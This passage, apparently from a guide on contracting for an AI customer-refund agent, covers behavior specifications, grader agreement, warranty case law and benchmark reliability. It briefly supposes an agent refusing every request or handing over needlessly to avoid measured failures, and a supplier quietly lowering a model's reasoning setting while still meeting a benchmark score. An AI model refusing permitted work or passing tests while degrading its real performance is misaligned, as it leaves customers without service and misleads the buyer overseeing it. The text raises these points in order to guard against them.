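A list of functions, like the one in the Fort Collins tender, suits software that someone can check item by item. For an agent, the drafter has to describe the situations it may meet and the range of acceptable responses. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, calls this description a behavior contract. It is a specification that the retailer would attach to the legal contract. Song has not tested the method in a controlled experiment and says so, but it makes a good drafting checklist.

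| Part | What it settles | For the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Context | What must be true before the agent acts | The customer has signed in, and the agent can read the order, the payment, the carrier's delivery record and the refund policy |
| Input | Which requests the specification covers | Any message in English, through the refund chat, about an order from the retailer's own website; not gift cards or shop purchases |
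| Acceptable outcomes | Every kind of response that counts as correct | Pay the right amount, refuse with a reason, ask for a missing fact, or hand over to a person, as the rules below require |
| Verdict | How to decide whether a conversation passed | A program checks any payment against the order and the policy, and a grader reads the replies; the conversation must pass both checks |
| Limits | What the agent may never exceed | $200 per refund without a person's approval, 10 seconds per reply, 15 replies before it hands over |

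The third part differs most from an ordinary software requirement. The agent may ask one question or three before settling a claim for a broken kettle, and may use any polite wording, so the specification has to define a set of good outcomes instead of one correct reply. It should also leave out how the supplier builds the agent. The supplier can then rewrite the agent's instructions or replace the model without amending the specification, and the retailer can hold each new version to the same rules.

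The retailer should write all this before the supplier starts building. Liang (2026), in *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems*, recommends that teams building any AI system first write their requirements and a set of tests that the current system fails, and then improve the system until it passes. Liang proposes an experiment to compare this with the usual approach but has not run it. The retailer also has to work out its own refund policy before it agrees a price, which is another reason to write early. De Beers's staff were still working out their requirements in front of Atos's analysts.

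### The refund agent's rules

The table refers to rules that keep their numbers permanently, as Song recommends, so that old test reports still make sense after the retailer revises the policy. The rules might read as follows.

1. The agent refunds unused items for 30 days after delivery and faulty items for 12 months.
2. It refunds the price that the customer paid. It adds the delivery charge only if the item was faulty or the wrong one.
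3. It pays only the card or account that paid for the order.
4. It gives order, address and payment details only to the customer who placed the order.
5. If the order system or the carrier's record does not respond, it makes no decision, tells the customer why and hands over to a person.
6. If it cannot tell which order or item the customer means, it asks.
7. It hands over to a person if the refund would exceed $200, if the customer disputes the carrier's record, or if the customer asks for a person.
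8. When it refuses, it names the rule and offers a review by a person.

Rule 5 covers treating a failed lookup as an answer, a mistake that Song considers common and costly. If the carrier's database is down and the agent concludes that parcels never arrived, it will pay for parcels that customers have already received.

The specification then has to define the failures, because they differ greatly in how much harm they do.

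- **Wrong amount.** The customer was entitled to a refund, and the agent paid a different sum. Paying $45 for a $40 kettle is an example.
- **Unauthorized refund.** The agent paid when the rules required it to refuse, ask or hand over, or it paid the wrong account. A refund of $250 without approval belongs here even if the customer was entitled to every dollar.
- **Exposure of another customer's data.** The agent revealed something from someone else's order, even if it was only a name and a street.

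If a conversation fails in more than one way, the contract should count it once, under the most serious failure. Data exposure would rank highest here and a wrong amount lowest. The contract should also set a separate limit for each class, because a single score can improve while serious failures increase. Suppose one version of the agent makes 50 wrong payments in 1,000 test conversations and exposes nobody's data. A new version makes 20 wrong payments and exposes data five times. The score rises from 95% to 97.5%, but the retailer should reject the new version because of the data exposures.

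### Refusing and handing over

An agent could avoid all of these failures by refusing every request or passing every customer to a person. The specification therefore has to treat wrongful refusals and needless handovers as failures too.

A refusal is correct if the policy rules out the refund, the agent gives the right reason, and the customer learns how to get a review. A handover is correct if one of the rules calls for it and the employee receives the order number and a summary, so that the customer doesn't have to start again. The agent should also record which rule it applied. If most handovers come from rule 5, the supplier needs to repair a connection to the carrier rather than adjust the agent's judgment.

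Needless handovers are expensive. Suppose the rules require a person in 20% of the 50,000 monthly conversations, and the agent hands over 40%. The retailer's staff then receive 10,000 conversations that the agent should have handled itself. At six minutes each, that is 1,000 hours a month, or about seven full-time employees.

How the retailer pays can make this better or worse. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield draw on a result from the economics of incentives, that rewarding the easily measured part of a job can take effort away from the rest. A teacher whose pay depends on test scores will teach to the test. If the retailer pays for each conversation the agent finishes alone, the supplier has a reason to make the agent keep customers it should hand over.

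The contract also needs to define what counts as a change and what counts as a detail, the question that divided De Beers and Atos. A new rule, a new source of data or a new channel, such as telephone calls, could count as a change. A new example of an existing rule could count as a detail, which the supplier handles at its own cost. If the retailer cuts the return period from 30 days to 14, that is a small change, and the price could include a dozen such edits a year. Song raises the specification's version number only when the required behavior changes, so the list of versions also records what the buyer has added, which the judge in De Beers had to reconstruct by comparing documents.

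### How differently graders read the same rules

AI developers have a similar drafting problem on a much larger scale. They write long documents, known as model specifications, that set out how their models should behave. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) looked for places where these documents leave room for interpretation, using more than 300,000 generated requests in which two reasonable principles conflict. In one, a user about to face the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs.

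Twelve leading models of the time answered the requests, and an automated grader scored each answer on a seven-point scale for how far it favored one principle or the other. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 cases, and most of the models diverged substantially in more than 70,000. The researchers designed the requests to be difficult, so a retailer would see such disagreement far less often in ordinary conversations, but a customer with a funeral suit is making this kind of request.

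The most important result for a contract is how often the graders disagreed. The researchers gave three AI models OpenAI's full published specification and asked them whether 5,000 answers from OpenAI's own models complied with it. One grader flagged 48% of the answers as a problem, and the other two flagged about 36%. The three pairs of graders agreed on 68%, 72% and 77% of the answers. Their Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several graders beyond what chance would produce, was 0.42, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

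In one case, a model wrote a home science course that left out evolution and climate change, as a parent had asked. One grader passed the course because everything in it was accurate, while another failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made the course as a whole inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and found that most came from different readings of the document and few from carelessness. The graders were AI models from 2025, and people or newer models might agree more often. Still, graders could disagree in the same way about whether a refund agent's reply is "accurate" if it correctly refuses a refund but does not mention that the customer could have a free repair.

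### Testing a clause before signing it

The parties can use this kind of disagreement to find unclear clauses while they are still easy to fix. Song recommends that at least two experts label a sample of cases separately, and treats persistent disagreement as a sign that the rule is ambiguous. For a contract, one expert should come from the retailer and another from the supplier. Two supervisors from the same department may agree only because they share habits, and in a dispute the two companies would be defending opposing readings of the clause.

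Suppose the draft includes a ninth rule, under which the agent must hand over to a person when a customer is upset. The two graders read the same 200 past conversations and decide, without conferring, whether the rule requires a handover in each one.

| | Supplier's grader: hand over | Supplier's grader: no need |
|---|---|---|
| **Retailer's grader: hand over** | 30 | 30 |
| **Retailer's grader: no need** | 20 | 120 |

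The graders agree on 150 of 200 conversations, or 75%, but much of that agreement would happen by chance because both usually answer "no need". The retailer's grader calls for a handover in 30% of conversations and the supplier's in 25%. If they were guessing at those rates, they would both say "hand over" in 7.5% of cases and both say "no need" in 52.5%, agreeing 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the version of the statistic for two graders, divides the agreement they achieved beyond chance by the most they could have achieved beyond chance, which here is (75 − 60) / (100 − 60), or about 0.38. Of the 80 conversations in which at least one grader wanted a handover, both wanted one in only 30.

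The parties then read the 50 disputed conversations together and find that the word "upset" caused the disagreements. They rewrite the rule so that the agent hands over when a customer threatens legal action, mentions an injury or a death, or rejects the agent's answer twice. The graders apply the new wording to 200 new conversations, because they have already discussed the old ones. They both call for a handover in 44, both see no need for one in 146, and disagree on 10. Agreement is 95% and kappa is about 0.86. The parties can attach a few of the disputed conversations to the contract as examples, with the agreed answer for each.

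No particular rate of disagreement among graders makes a clause safe, but the parties can compare that rate with the compliance rate they want to promise. If graders disagree about 5% of conversations, a promise of 99% compliance with the clause is close to meaningless, because the disputed conversations outnumber the failures it allows. Correcting for graders' mistakes is a separate task that belongs in the design of the acceptance test.

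The method works badly for rare events. In 200 ordinary conversations the agent may never expose another customer's data, so the graders would agree perfectly but learn nothing about the clause. The parties should write test cases for such clauses, including awkward ones, such as a wife asking about an order that her husband placed from their shared address.

High agreement shows that both sides understand a rule the same way, but it doesn't prove that the rule is good. If agreement stays low after two or three rewrites, the decision probably depends on judgment that neither side can put into words. The retailer can then send those conversations to a person instead of letting the agent decide.

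## Choosing what the supplier promises

A specification describes what the refund agent should do, but the contract must also state what the supplier owes if the agent falls short. Suppliers usually make one or more of three promises. The choice matters most when something goes wrong even though everyone did their job properly.

| Promise | What the buyer has to show | A breach by the refund agent's supplier |
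|---|---|---|
| Reasonable skill and care | A competent firm would have worked differently | The supplier never tested what happens when the carrier's database is down |
| Match to the specification | The agent does something the document rules out | The agent pays $250 without a person's approval, although the supplier tested it thoroughly |
| Fitness for purpose | The agent does not achieve the purpose the buyer made known | The agent follows every rule, but the retailer loses more money to false claims than before |

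The breach in the last row could happen like this. The retailer tells the supplier in writing that the agent must not increase losses from false claims, which were $30,000 a month when people handled refunds. The supplier builds the agent competently, and it follows all eight rules in the specification. Two months after go-live, a widely shared social media post gives people wording to claim that a kettle has stopped working. The rules allow refunds on faulty items for 12 months and don't require a photograph or a return, so the agent pays. False claims rise to $90,000 a month.

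The supplier has broken only the promise of fitness for purpose. The agent did what the specification required, and the supplier could not have known about the post. But if most competent firms would have asked why the rules required no photograph, the supplier has also failed to use reasonable skill and care. The supplier will answer that the retailer wrote the rules and should bear the cost of a gap in them, an argument similar to one English judges have heard about wind turbines.

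### When the agreed method is wrong

The energy company E.ON hired the Danish contractor MT Højgaard in 2006 to design and install foundations for two wind farms in the Solway Firth, off the west coast of Britain. The contract required Højgaard to follow J101, a design standard published by the Norwegian certification body DNV, and to produce a design that would "ensure a lifetime of 20 years". One figure in J101, used to calculate how well the grouted joints would hold, was wrong by a factor of about ten. Højgaard used the figure, DNV approved the design, and the foundations began to slip in April 2010, 14 months after completion.

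The two companies agreed that repairs would cost €26.25 million and left the courts to decide who would pay. The trial judge found that Højgaard had not been negligent but held it liable for the 20-year promise. The Court of Appeal disagreed, calling that promise "too slender a thread" to support a warranty. The Supreme Court unanimously sided with E.ON (UKSC Blog, *New Judgment*, 2017).

Lord Neuberger (2017), in *MT Højgaard A/S v E.ON Climate & Renewables UK Robin Rigg East*, held that the J101 standard did not excuse the contractor, Højgaard. The contract described its technical requirements as minimums, so where two of them differed, the stricter one prevailed. He would have reached the same result without that wording, because Højgaard could have built stronger joints than J101 required without breaking the contract. He also relied on older cases, including a Scottish one from 1885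 in which shipbuilders had agreed to build a ship to a model the customer had approved and to make it carry 1,800 tons. No ship built to that model could carry that much, but the builders still had to pay damages.

Under English law, a supplier that agrees both to apply the retailer's refund rules and to keep losses from rising probably takes the risk that the rules let false claims through, though this depends on the wording of the contract. Lord Neuberger accepted that in some contracts the promised result covers only the parts of the design that the customer did not dictate. A supplier that wants this limit should write it into the contract.

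Højgaard also argued that the parties would not have "tucked away" such a heavy obligation in a technical document. The judges rejected this argument because the contract made the technical document binding. If a supplier's lawyers negotiate the main agreement and leave the schedules to the engineers, they may therefore miss the most expensive promise in the deal.

The promise E.ON received was weaker than it looked, though, because other clauses barred most claims that E.ON had not made within 24 months of taking over the works. If the joints had held for three years, E.ON would probably have had to pay for the repairs itself.

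### A hotel and its missing manual

Most buyers of standard software have no 20-year promise to rely on. The Kingsway Hall, a hotel in central London, bought a booking system called Entirety from Red Sky, which was ending support for the hotel's old one. The system went live in October 2006, and problems began within a fortnight. After months of conference calls and promised repairs, the hotel rejected the software in mid-April 2007, according to iTnews' *How to reject unfit software*.

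Red Sky's standard terms excluded every promise about quality and fitness except one, that the programs would provide the functions set out in the "Operating Documents". Red Sky did not supply those documents before the hotel signed, so its only promise had no content. If Red Sky broke that promise, the hotel could demand only the company's ordinary support service.

The High Court refused to apply these terms in 2010, according to the extract from the judgment published by SCL. The terms were based on the customer having studied the documents and chosen for itself, but the hotel had relied on Red Sky's advice that Entirety would suit a busy hotel. The judge added that the exclusions were unreasonable under the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, which limits how far a business can exclude its liability. They removed the hotel's protection without giving it anything in return, and the two sides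 had negotiated only price and payment. Red Sky had also supplied Entirety to other hotels and was better placed to know its likely defects. Red Sky replied that there were more than thirty competing systems on the market and that the hotel had received a discount, but the judge did not think this made the parties equals.

Without the exclusions, the judge implied into the contract a promise that the software would be fit for its purpose. He described that purpose as including quicker check-in, accurate group bookings, and higher revenue and occupancy, though revenue and occupancy depend on much besides the software. The hotel recovered more than £110,000 on a package that cost about £18,000.

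The ruling helps buyers with lawyers less than it seems to. The hotel did not ask for the missing documents before it signed, although the contract referred to them, and Anne Petterd of the law firm Baker & McKenzie told iTnews she would have liked the judge to address this in more detail. A retailer that clicks to accept an AI supplier's terms is in much the same position as the hotel, but one that negotiates for three months and wins some changes will struggle to argue that the remaining terms are unreasonable.

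### Promises the law adds

The hotel won on a promise that Red Sky had tried to exclude, because English statutes add some terms to a sale whether or not the parties write them down. Section 14 of the Sale of Goods Act 1979 requires goods sold by a business to be of satisfactory quality, and the Kingsway judge relied on the same section for the promise that the goods would be fit for their purpose. For services, the Supply of Goods and Services Act 1982 adds only a promise of reasonable care and skill.

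The duty on sellers of goods is strict. In Frost v Aylesbury Dairy (1905), a woman died of typhoid from infected milk, and the dairy was liable to her husband even though no amount of skill would have let it detect the infection (recounted in a legal guide by NWTF, 2012).

American law on goods is similar, but a seller can avoid it more easily. Nearly every state has adopted Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model law on sales. Section 2-314, set out in New York State Senate's *Implied Warranty*, adds a warranty that goods are merchantable, which means among other things that they are fit for their ordinary purposes. Section 2-315 adds a warranty of fitness for a particular purpose if the seller has reason to know that purpose and that the buyer is relying on the seller's judgment. The official comment, which D.C. Council (1963) prints with the section, gives the example of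 shoes, which should be fit for walking on ordinary ground. A seller who picks out a pair for a mountaineer also promises that they are fit for climbing.

According to the same comment, a buyer who insists on a particular brand is not relying on the seller, so no such warranty arises. A retailer that insists, against the supplier's advice, on a refund agent built on one named model may lose this protection if the model causes the problem. If the supplier recommended the model, the retailer should keep the email recommending it.

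A seller can exclude these warranties under section 2-316, reproduced in New York State Senate's *Exclusion or Modification of Warranties* (2014). A written exclusion of merchantability must use that word and be conspicuous, and an exclusion of fitness must be in writing and conspicuous. A seller can also sell the goods "as is", which normally removes all implied warranties. A buyer who examines the goods before signing, or refuses to, has no implied warranty against defects that the examination should have revealed. That is another reason for the retailer to rerun a sample of its own conversations before it signs.

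Exclusions work less well against promises the seller has made. In Rottner v AVG, a 2013 case about a program for tuning up computers, a federal court in Massachusetts noted that a general disclaimer of all warranties "cannot reduce the seller's obligation" to match its own description of the goods, as LexBlog reports. A written description of what the agent does therefore protects an American buyer better than any warranty the law would imply.

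### Whether an AI agent counts as goods

Article 2 applies only if the software counts as goods. American courts have disagreed about this for decades, usually asking whether the deal was mainly for a product or mainly for labor. Gottlieb argues in a law review note that this test was never designed for software and proposes separate rules for contracts that substantially involve it.

*Marquette University v. Kuali, Inc.* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, 2022) is a useful warning for anyone buying an AI agent. Marquette prepared a federal grant application in software that Kuali ran on its own servers. A bug counted some entries twice, which pushed the budget over the $3.75 million maximum, and the agency rejected the application even though it had scored it very highly. Marquette had submitted it only hours before the deadline, so nobody had time to correct the error.

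Marquette University sued for nearly $4.5 million, but its contract allowed it only to terminate and recover prepaid fees. Marquette tried to avoid that limit by relying on the UCC's rules for the sale of goods, which let a buyer claim the ordinary remedies if the contract's only remedy fails of its essential purpose. The judge noted that most courts treat software as goods. But Marquette could have had Kuali's software almost free, and paid more than $37,000 a year because it lacked the staff and equipment to run the software itself. The contract was therefore mainly for services, so the UCC did not apply and Marquette recovered nothing.

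A refund agent that runs on the supplier's servers for a monthly fee looks a lot like Kuali's product, especially if the supplier builds it on a model that anyone can download for free. A supplier that charges mainly for its own software would be easier to treat as a seller of goods. Another judge might also weigh the same facts differently.

Amendments to the UCC proposed in 2022 would soften the all-or-nothing result. According to Law360's *Mass. Bill May Alter Deals Involving Both Goods And Services*, in states that adopt them, Article 2 applies to the goods in a mixed deal even if the deal is mainly for services, unless the parties agree otherwise. Someone still has to decide which part of a hosted AI agent is goods.

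English law is also uncertain on whether software counts as goods, although the Kingsway judge applied the law on goods to a hotel's booking system. In St Albans v ICL (1996) an appeal judge, Sir Iain Glidewell, thought that a disk is goods but the program on it is not. He would still have implied a promise that the program was reasonably fit for its purpose. The retailer can avoid the question by writing its own warranty.

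### When the written warranty is too short

A written warranty can also leave the buyer worse off than it expects. The family-run seafood distributor Samuels and Son sued the software maker Infor over an ERP system, alleging fraud and breach of contract and warranty, and called the contract "doomed from the start" (Sambides, 2023, *Distributor Samuels & Son sues software firm over contract ‘doomed from the start’*).

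The buyer had agreed to a standard limited warranty that lasted only for a set period. *Gadzooks* (2025), an article on the case, treats this as one of the main lessons and describes the buyer's attempt to rely on implied warranties as vain. It also bluntly criticizes the contract for not recording what the seller had promised beforehand. The buyer sued only the software maker, not the firm that installed the system.

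A warranty that starts on delivery can expire while the integrator is still configuring the software. The problem is worse with an AI agent, because the supplier may replace the model in the fifth month, and a 90-day warranty would not cover the new one. The refund agent's warranty should start at go-live, last as long as the retailer pays for the service, and cover every new version.

If the agent misreads a policy, the integrator can blame the model, and the model's developer can blame the integrator's instructions. The retailer should therefore get its warranty from one company, normally the integrator, and the warranty should cover the agent's behavior whichever component caused the failure.

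### Many small errors

Suppose the warranty is in force and the agent breaks it a thousand times a month with payments that are each wrong by $40. No single error is serious, and a supplier will describe each one as a teething problem. The same issue arose in a dispute between the British energy company Centrica and the consultancy Accenture over a billing system. Centrica's rights depended partly on whether Accenture's breach of warranty was "fundamental", and Accenture argued that none of the individual faults was serious enough to qualify.

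In a preliminary ruling in 2009, the High Court in London decided for Centrica on nine of ten points about the contract's meaning. IEEE Spectrum's *Centrica's Project Jupiter Lawsuit Scores More Blows Against Accenture* lists them. Centrica could combine individual breaches into one fundamental breach. It had to show only that the faults would have done severe harm if Accenture had left them alone, not that they had already done so when it gave notice. It could also claim for compensation paid to customers. The judge made no finding that the billing system was defective, and Accenture said it would appeal.

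The ruling depended on that contract's wording, so the retailer should not assume that small errors will be counted together under its own contract. This matters because most of an AI agent's failures will be small. The contract can remove the doubt by stating that if wrong payments in any month exceed the agreed limit, the excess counts as one serious defect, whatever the size of each payment.

### What AI suppliers offer

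AI suppliers' standard terms usually offer much less than any of this. According to Baker Donelson's *Artificial Intelligence as a Litigation Multiplier*, a law firm's general account, most combine broad disclaimers and "as-is" wording with a term that makes the customer responsible for having a person check the outputs. Many suppliers also keep the right to change their usage policies and features with little notice.

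The checking term makes sense for an employee who asks a chatbot to draft a letter, but very little for the refund agent. Spending two minutes checking each of 50,000 conversations a month would take the retailer about 1,670 hours of staff time, or roughly twelve full-time employees, to do the work it bought the agent to avoid. Baker Donelson expects buyers to argue that such terms contradict how the supplier marketed the tool, and suppliers to answer that the customer agreed not to rely on the outputs. A buyer whose contract describes the agent as deciding refunds without supervision has the stronger argument, but it should still delete the checking term.

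Some suppliers promise uptime, the share of time when the service responds. A promise of 99.9% allows about 43 minutes of interruption in a 30-day month. Uptime is easy to measure and the promise is worth having, but an agent that approved every fraudulent refund request could still meet it.

The agent's integrator may buy the model as is and sell the finished agent with a warranty, which leaves it liable for model failures that the model's vendor doesn't cover. This is why integrators often resist promises about behavior, and their reluctance is reasonable if they can't check or replace the model. An integrator that can test several models on the retailer's conversations and switch between them has much more control.

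The terms can also conflict. If the integrator adds the agent to a software service that the retailer already uses, the old agreement, the AI supplement and the model developer's usage policy may all apply. Baker Donelson warns that the parties often fail to say which prevails. The negotiated warranty should prevail over every document that the supplier can change on its own.

Public buyers have started to ask for more than private ones usually get. Model clauses for European public buyers of AI, revised in 2025, have the supplier record the system's accuracy levels and the measures behind them in an annex. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-22 encourages federal agencies to use performance-based contracts for AI. Its December 2025 memorandum M-26-04 requires contract terms on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" when agencies buy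 language models.

The European annex is the best of these for a retailer to copy because it leaves a space for a number. A term such as "truth-seeking" has the same weakness that "robust" had in the Post Office case, so an agency that wants to enforce it will have to agree with the supplier on how to measure it.

### Whether a supplier can sensibly promise a result

Suppliers have a reasonable argument for refusing to promise outcomes. A language model's output varies, customers can write anything, and the retailer can change its prices or policy at any time. A supplier that promised to handle every refund correctly would soon break that promise. The Kingsway ruling also shows how broadly a judge can define the purpose a product must serve, and no booking system can guarantee that a hotel fills its rooms. A supplier that accepted such risks would have to charge for them, so careful buyers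 might subsidize careless ones.

But people have long promised results from things that vary. The dairy in 1905 could not inspect its milk for typhoid and was still liable. Section 2-314 of the UCC requires merchantable goods to be of even kind only "within the variations permitted by the agreement". The supplier also knows far more than the retailer about how often its agent fails, and it can spread the cost of failures across many customers. A supplier that advertises 95% accuracy is already treating its agent's performance as predictable.

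I think the objections defeat a promise of perfection and leave a promise about frequency untouched.

Lord Neuberger came close to this in the wind farm case. He asked what a promise to "ensure" a 20-year life could mean when nobody can guarantee that a structure will survive at sea. J101's target was a yearly chance of failure between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000, and he would have read that risk into the contract. He did not have to decide the point, because Højgaard had broken the promise on either reading. Over 20 years, a yearly chance of one in 10,000 comes to about 0.2%. So a promise of a result can include a stated chance of failure, and the supplier is still liable if its product is much more likely to fail than that.

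Failure rates are easier to check for the refund agent than for the wind farms. Nobody can check a yearly failure rate of one in 10,000 by watching two wind farms, but the agent handles 50,000 conversations a month, so its common failures will show up within weeks. Its rare failures, such as exposing another customer's data, are still hard to measure.

### A maximum failure rate for a stated mix of requests

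A failure rate means little without a description of the work, because some requests are much harder than others. Engineers call this description an operating profile. It lists the kinds of requests and conditions the system will meet and how often each occurs. The retailer can draw one up from a year of past conversations, including the weeks after Christmas. The limits below are for unauthorized refunds.

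| Request | Share of conversations | Conversations a month | Maximum rate of unauthorized refunds | Maximum a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return of an unused item | 50% | 25,000 | 0.4% | 100 |
| Missing parcel | 25% | 12,500 | 0.8% | 100 |
| Faulty item | 20% | 10,000 | 1% | 100 |
| Attempted fraud | 5% | 2,500 | 8% | 200 |
| **Total** | **100%** | **50,000** | **1%** | **500** |

Attempted fraud accounts for 5% of the work but 40% of the permitted failures. If its share doubles to 10% and ordinary returns fall to 45%, an agent that performs exactly at its limits will make 690 unauthorized refunds instead of 500. That raises the overall rate from 1% to 1.38%, although the agent has not changed.

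With a single limit of 1%, the retailer would claim a breach and the supplier would blame the customers. The table in the contract gives each side the risk it can do more about. Here the supplier has kept its promise, and the retailer pays for the extra 190 refunds, about $7,600 a month at $40 each. If the agent's failure rate on faulty items rises to 2%, the supplier is in breach whatever the mix.

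The profile should also cover conditions, such as how often the carrier's database is unavailable, and the parties should update the shares every few months. The contract should name who sorts a sample of conversations into these categories, because attempted fraud is hard to recognize until later. It also needs separate limits on the specification's other failures, including wrongful refusals and needless handovers. When the parties design the acceptance test, they should work out how many conversations they need to check before they can trust a measured rate.

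The retailer should expect the supplier to want some margin between the rate it measures and the rate it promises. If the supplier's tests show 0.6% on faulty items, a promise of 1% is fair. A promise of 5% would suggest that the supplier doesn't trust its own tests or hopes the retailer won't examine them.

A maximum failure rate would not protect the retailer from the post that taught people to claim for working kettles, because the agent followed the rules each time it paid. The retailer can cover part of that risk by having the supplier promise to run the service with reasonable skill and care. The supplier would review a sample of conversations every week, report any new pattern of claims within two working days, and propose a change to the rules. The retailer would then decide whether to require a photograph. To move the whole loss to the supplier, the retailer would need a promise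 that false claims will not exceed $30,000 a month, and it should ask what that would cost. In the example, the loss exceeded that figure by $60,000 a month, so even an expensive promise might be worth buying.

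## What benchmark scores leave out

Instead of agreeing to a table of maximum failure rates, a supplier may offer the retailer a simpler promise that the refund agent will score at least 95% on a named benchmark. If the agent does, the retailer accepts it and pays. The test is cheap, somebody else has already written the questions, and the two sides have little to argue about once they have the score. But an agent can reach that score and still treat the retailer's customers badly, and research from 2025 and 2026 gives several reasons why.

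### Fixed questions and the wider task

A benchmark score can describe how a system did on the test questions, or estimate how it would do on all similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls the first "benchmark accuracy" and the second "generalized accuracy". Testers often publish one percentage without saying which they mean.

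The margin of error on a benchmark score depends on whether the score is meant to describe only the test conversations or also the ones customers will write. Suppose the supplier runs its 1,200 test conversations a hundred times each, and the agent always gets the same 1,140 right and the same 60 wrong. The agent's accuracy on the benchmark is exactly 95%. Its accuracy on customers' conversations is still uncertain by about 1.2 percentage points either way, and the supplier can reduce that uncertainty only by testing more conversations, not by repeating the same ones.

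Keller and colleagues tested 22 leading models on three well-known benchmarks. NIST's announcement of the work, *New Report*, gives results for one of them, a set of hard science questions called GPQA-Diamond. The margins of error were wider for generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on the wider population of questions. Some pairs of models differed significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on that wider population. A buyer who paid extra for the higher scorer in such a pair might be paying for luck in which questions the benchmark included.

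The announcement also compares two reasoning tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. One has word problems about small tables of data, and the other asks whether an argument is logically valid. Models were more likely to get the same question right on one run and wrong on the next on the logic problems than on the table problems. The table problems differed more from each other in how often models got them right.

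Even generalized accuracy covers only questions similar to those tested. *Validity*, a chapter of a book that a Stanford lab has put online, explains that bigger question sets and better statistics don't show whether a score carries over to other formats or to the conditions of real use. The supplier's 1,200 conversations came from three clothing retailers. If the buyer sells kettles, its customers will describe faults that those conversations don't cover.

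### One attempt and every attempt

Two refund agents can both score 90% on the same test but fail in different ways. Agent A always handles nine kinds of conversation correctly and always fails the tenth, while Agent B handles every kind correctly 90% of the time, at random. The agents differ on both pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

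| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 90% | 90% |
| At least one of four attempts (pass@4) | 90% | 99.99% |
| All four attempts (pass^4) | 90% | 65.6% |

Agent B's figures come from assuming that its attempts are independent, so that pass@4 is 1 − 0.1⁴ and pass^4 is 0.9⁴.

Pass@k is useful to developers, who can ask a model for four versions of a function, run the tests and keep the one that works. The retailer can't do that with refunds, because nobody throws away the bad answers before the customer sees them.

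Both agents make 5,000 mistakes in 50,000 conversations, but the retailer can do more about Agent A's because they all occur in one kind of conversation. Once the retailer has identified that kind, it can send those conversations to a person. It can't do this for Agent B, whose mistakes could turn up anywhere, and which will treat two customers with the same complaint differently.

Random failures also make it easier for fraudsters to succeed by retrying. If an agent randomly pays 8% of fraudulent claims, the maximum in the retailer's contract, a fraudster who opens a new chat after each refusal has a 34% chance of getting paid within five attempts. Retrying would not work against an agent that always refused that claim. But Agent A has its own weakness, because anyone who discovers wording that works can use it again and tell others.

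### Humanity's First Exam

Google researchers Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues measured this gap in current models in *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026). They wrote questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. They kept an original question only if at least three of four people answered it correctly. Each original has three variants, which change the names, the order or the layout but keep the logic. The test has 136 families of four questions, 544 in all.

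The researchers ran each of 18 models six times on every question and calculated pass^4 from the number of correct runs. A model that gets a question right in five of the six runs scores 83% on a single try. Its pass^4 is 33%, because only five of the 15 ways to choose four runs from the six leave out the wrong one. The researchers multiplied the pass^4 of the four questions in a family to get the chance that a model succeeds on all 16 attempts, four at each version.

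The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on one try. Each got at least one attempt right in every family, but their average chance of getting all 16 attempts right was 85.8%.

| Model | One try | All 16 attempts in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
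| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Sixteen out of sixteen is a strict standard. A model that was right 99% of the time, with its errors spread at random, would meet it in only 85% of families. The top five models averaged about 97% on one try, so they would have met it in roughly 60% of families if their mistakes had been random. They did much better because their mistakes cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on every run, and the other half from answers that changed between runs.

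A buyer should worry more that a model's performance on one version of a question revealed little about its performance on the next. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on only one question, and the model got the other three right on all six runs. A refund agent that correctly handles a parcel left with a neighbor may therefore fail when the customer tells the same story in a different order.

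The test also detected a change of settings that a single score would have largely missed. Developers let customers choose how much reasoning a model does before it answers, and more reasoning costs more. When Kelly and colleagues switched GPT-6.2 Astra from its highest tested setting to a low one, its one-try score fell from 97.8% to 94.9%, but its chance of getting a whole family right fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. A supplier that cut its costs this way after acceptance could still meet a promise of 94% on the benchmark. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats evidence as valid only for the exact configuration that produced it, and calls for retesting whenever the model, instructions or tools change.

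The exam is a poor forecast of how the agent will handle refunds. It includes only questions that at least one model got wrong while the test was being written, so failure rates are higher than for ordinary requests. Models answer each question in a single reply without tools, whereas the refund agent holds a conversation and looks up orders. Misreading an image caused 73% of the wrong answers. On question families without images, the nine best models got all 16 attempts right 83% to 97% of the time, against 64% to 89% on families with images. Refund chats are mostly text, but if the retailer responds to a wave of false kettle claims by requiring photographs, the agent will have to interpret images, which is where these models are weakest.

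People aren't perfect at this either. On the original questions in the final test, a single person got 90.8% right.

### What an average hides

A success rate also counts all failures equally and doesn't show what triggers them. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used ideas from aviation and nuclear engineering to build a fuller profile of agents' reliability. They tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One of their two benchmarks, GAIA, consists of research tasks for a general assistant. The other, τ-bench, is much closer to the refund agent because it simulates customer service, with an agent that talks to customers and can change bookings and pay refunds.

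| Dimension | How the researchers tested it | What it means for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Ran each task five times | The same claim gets the same decision |
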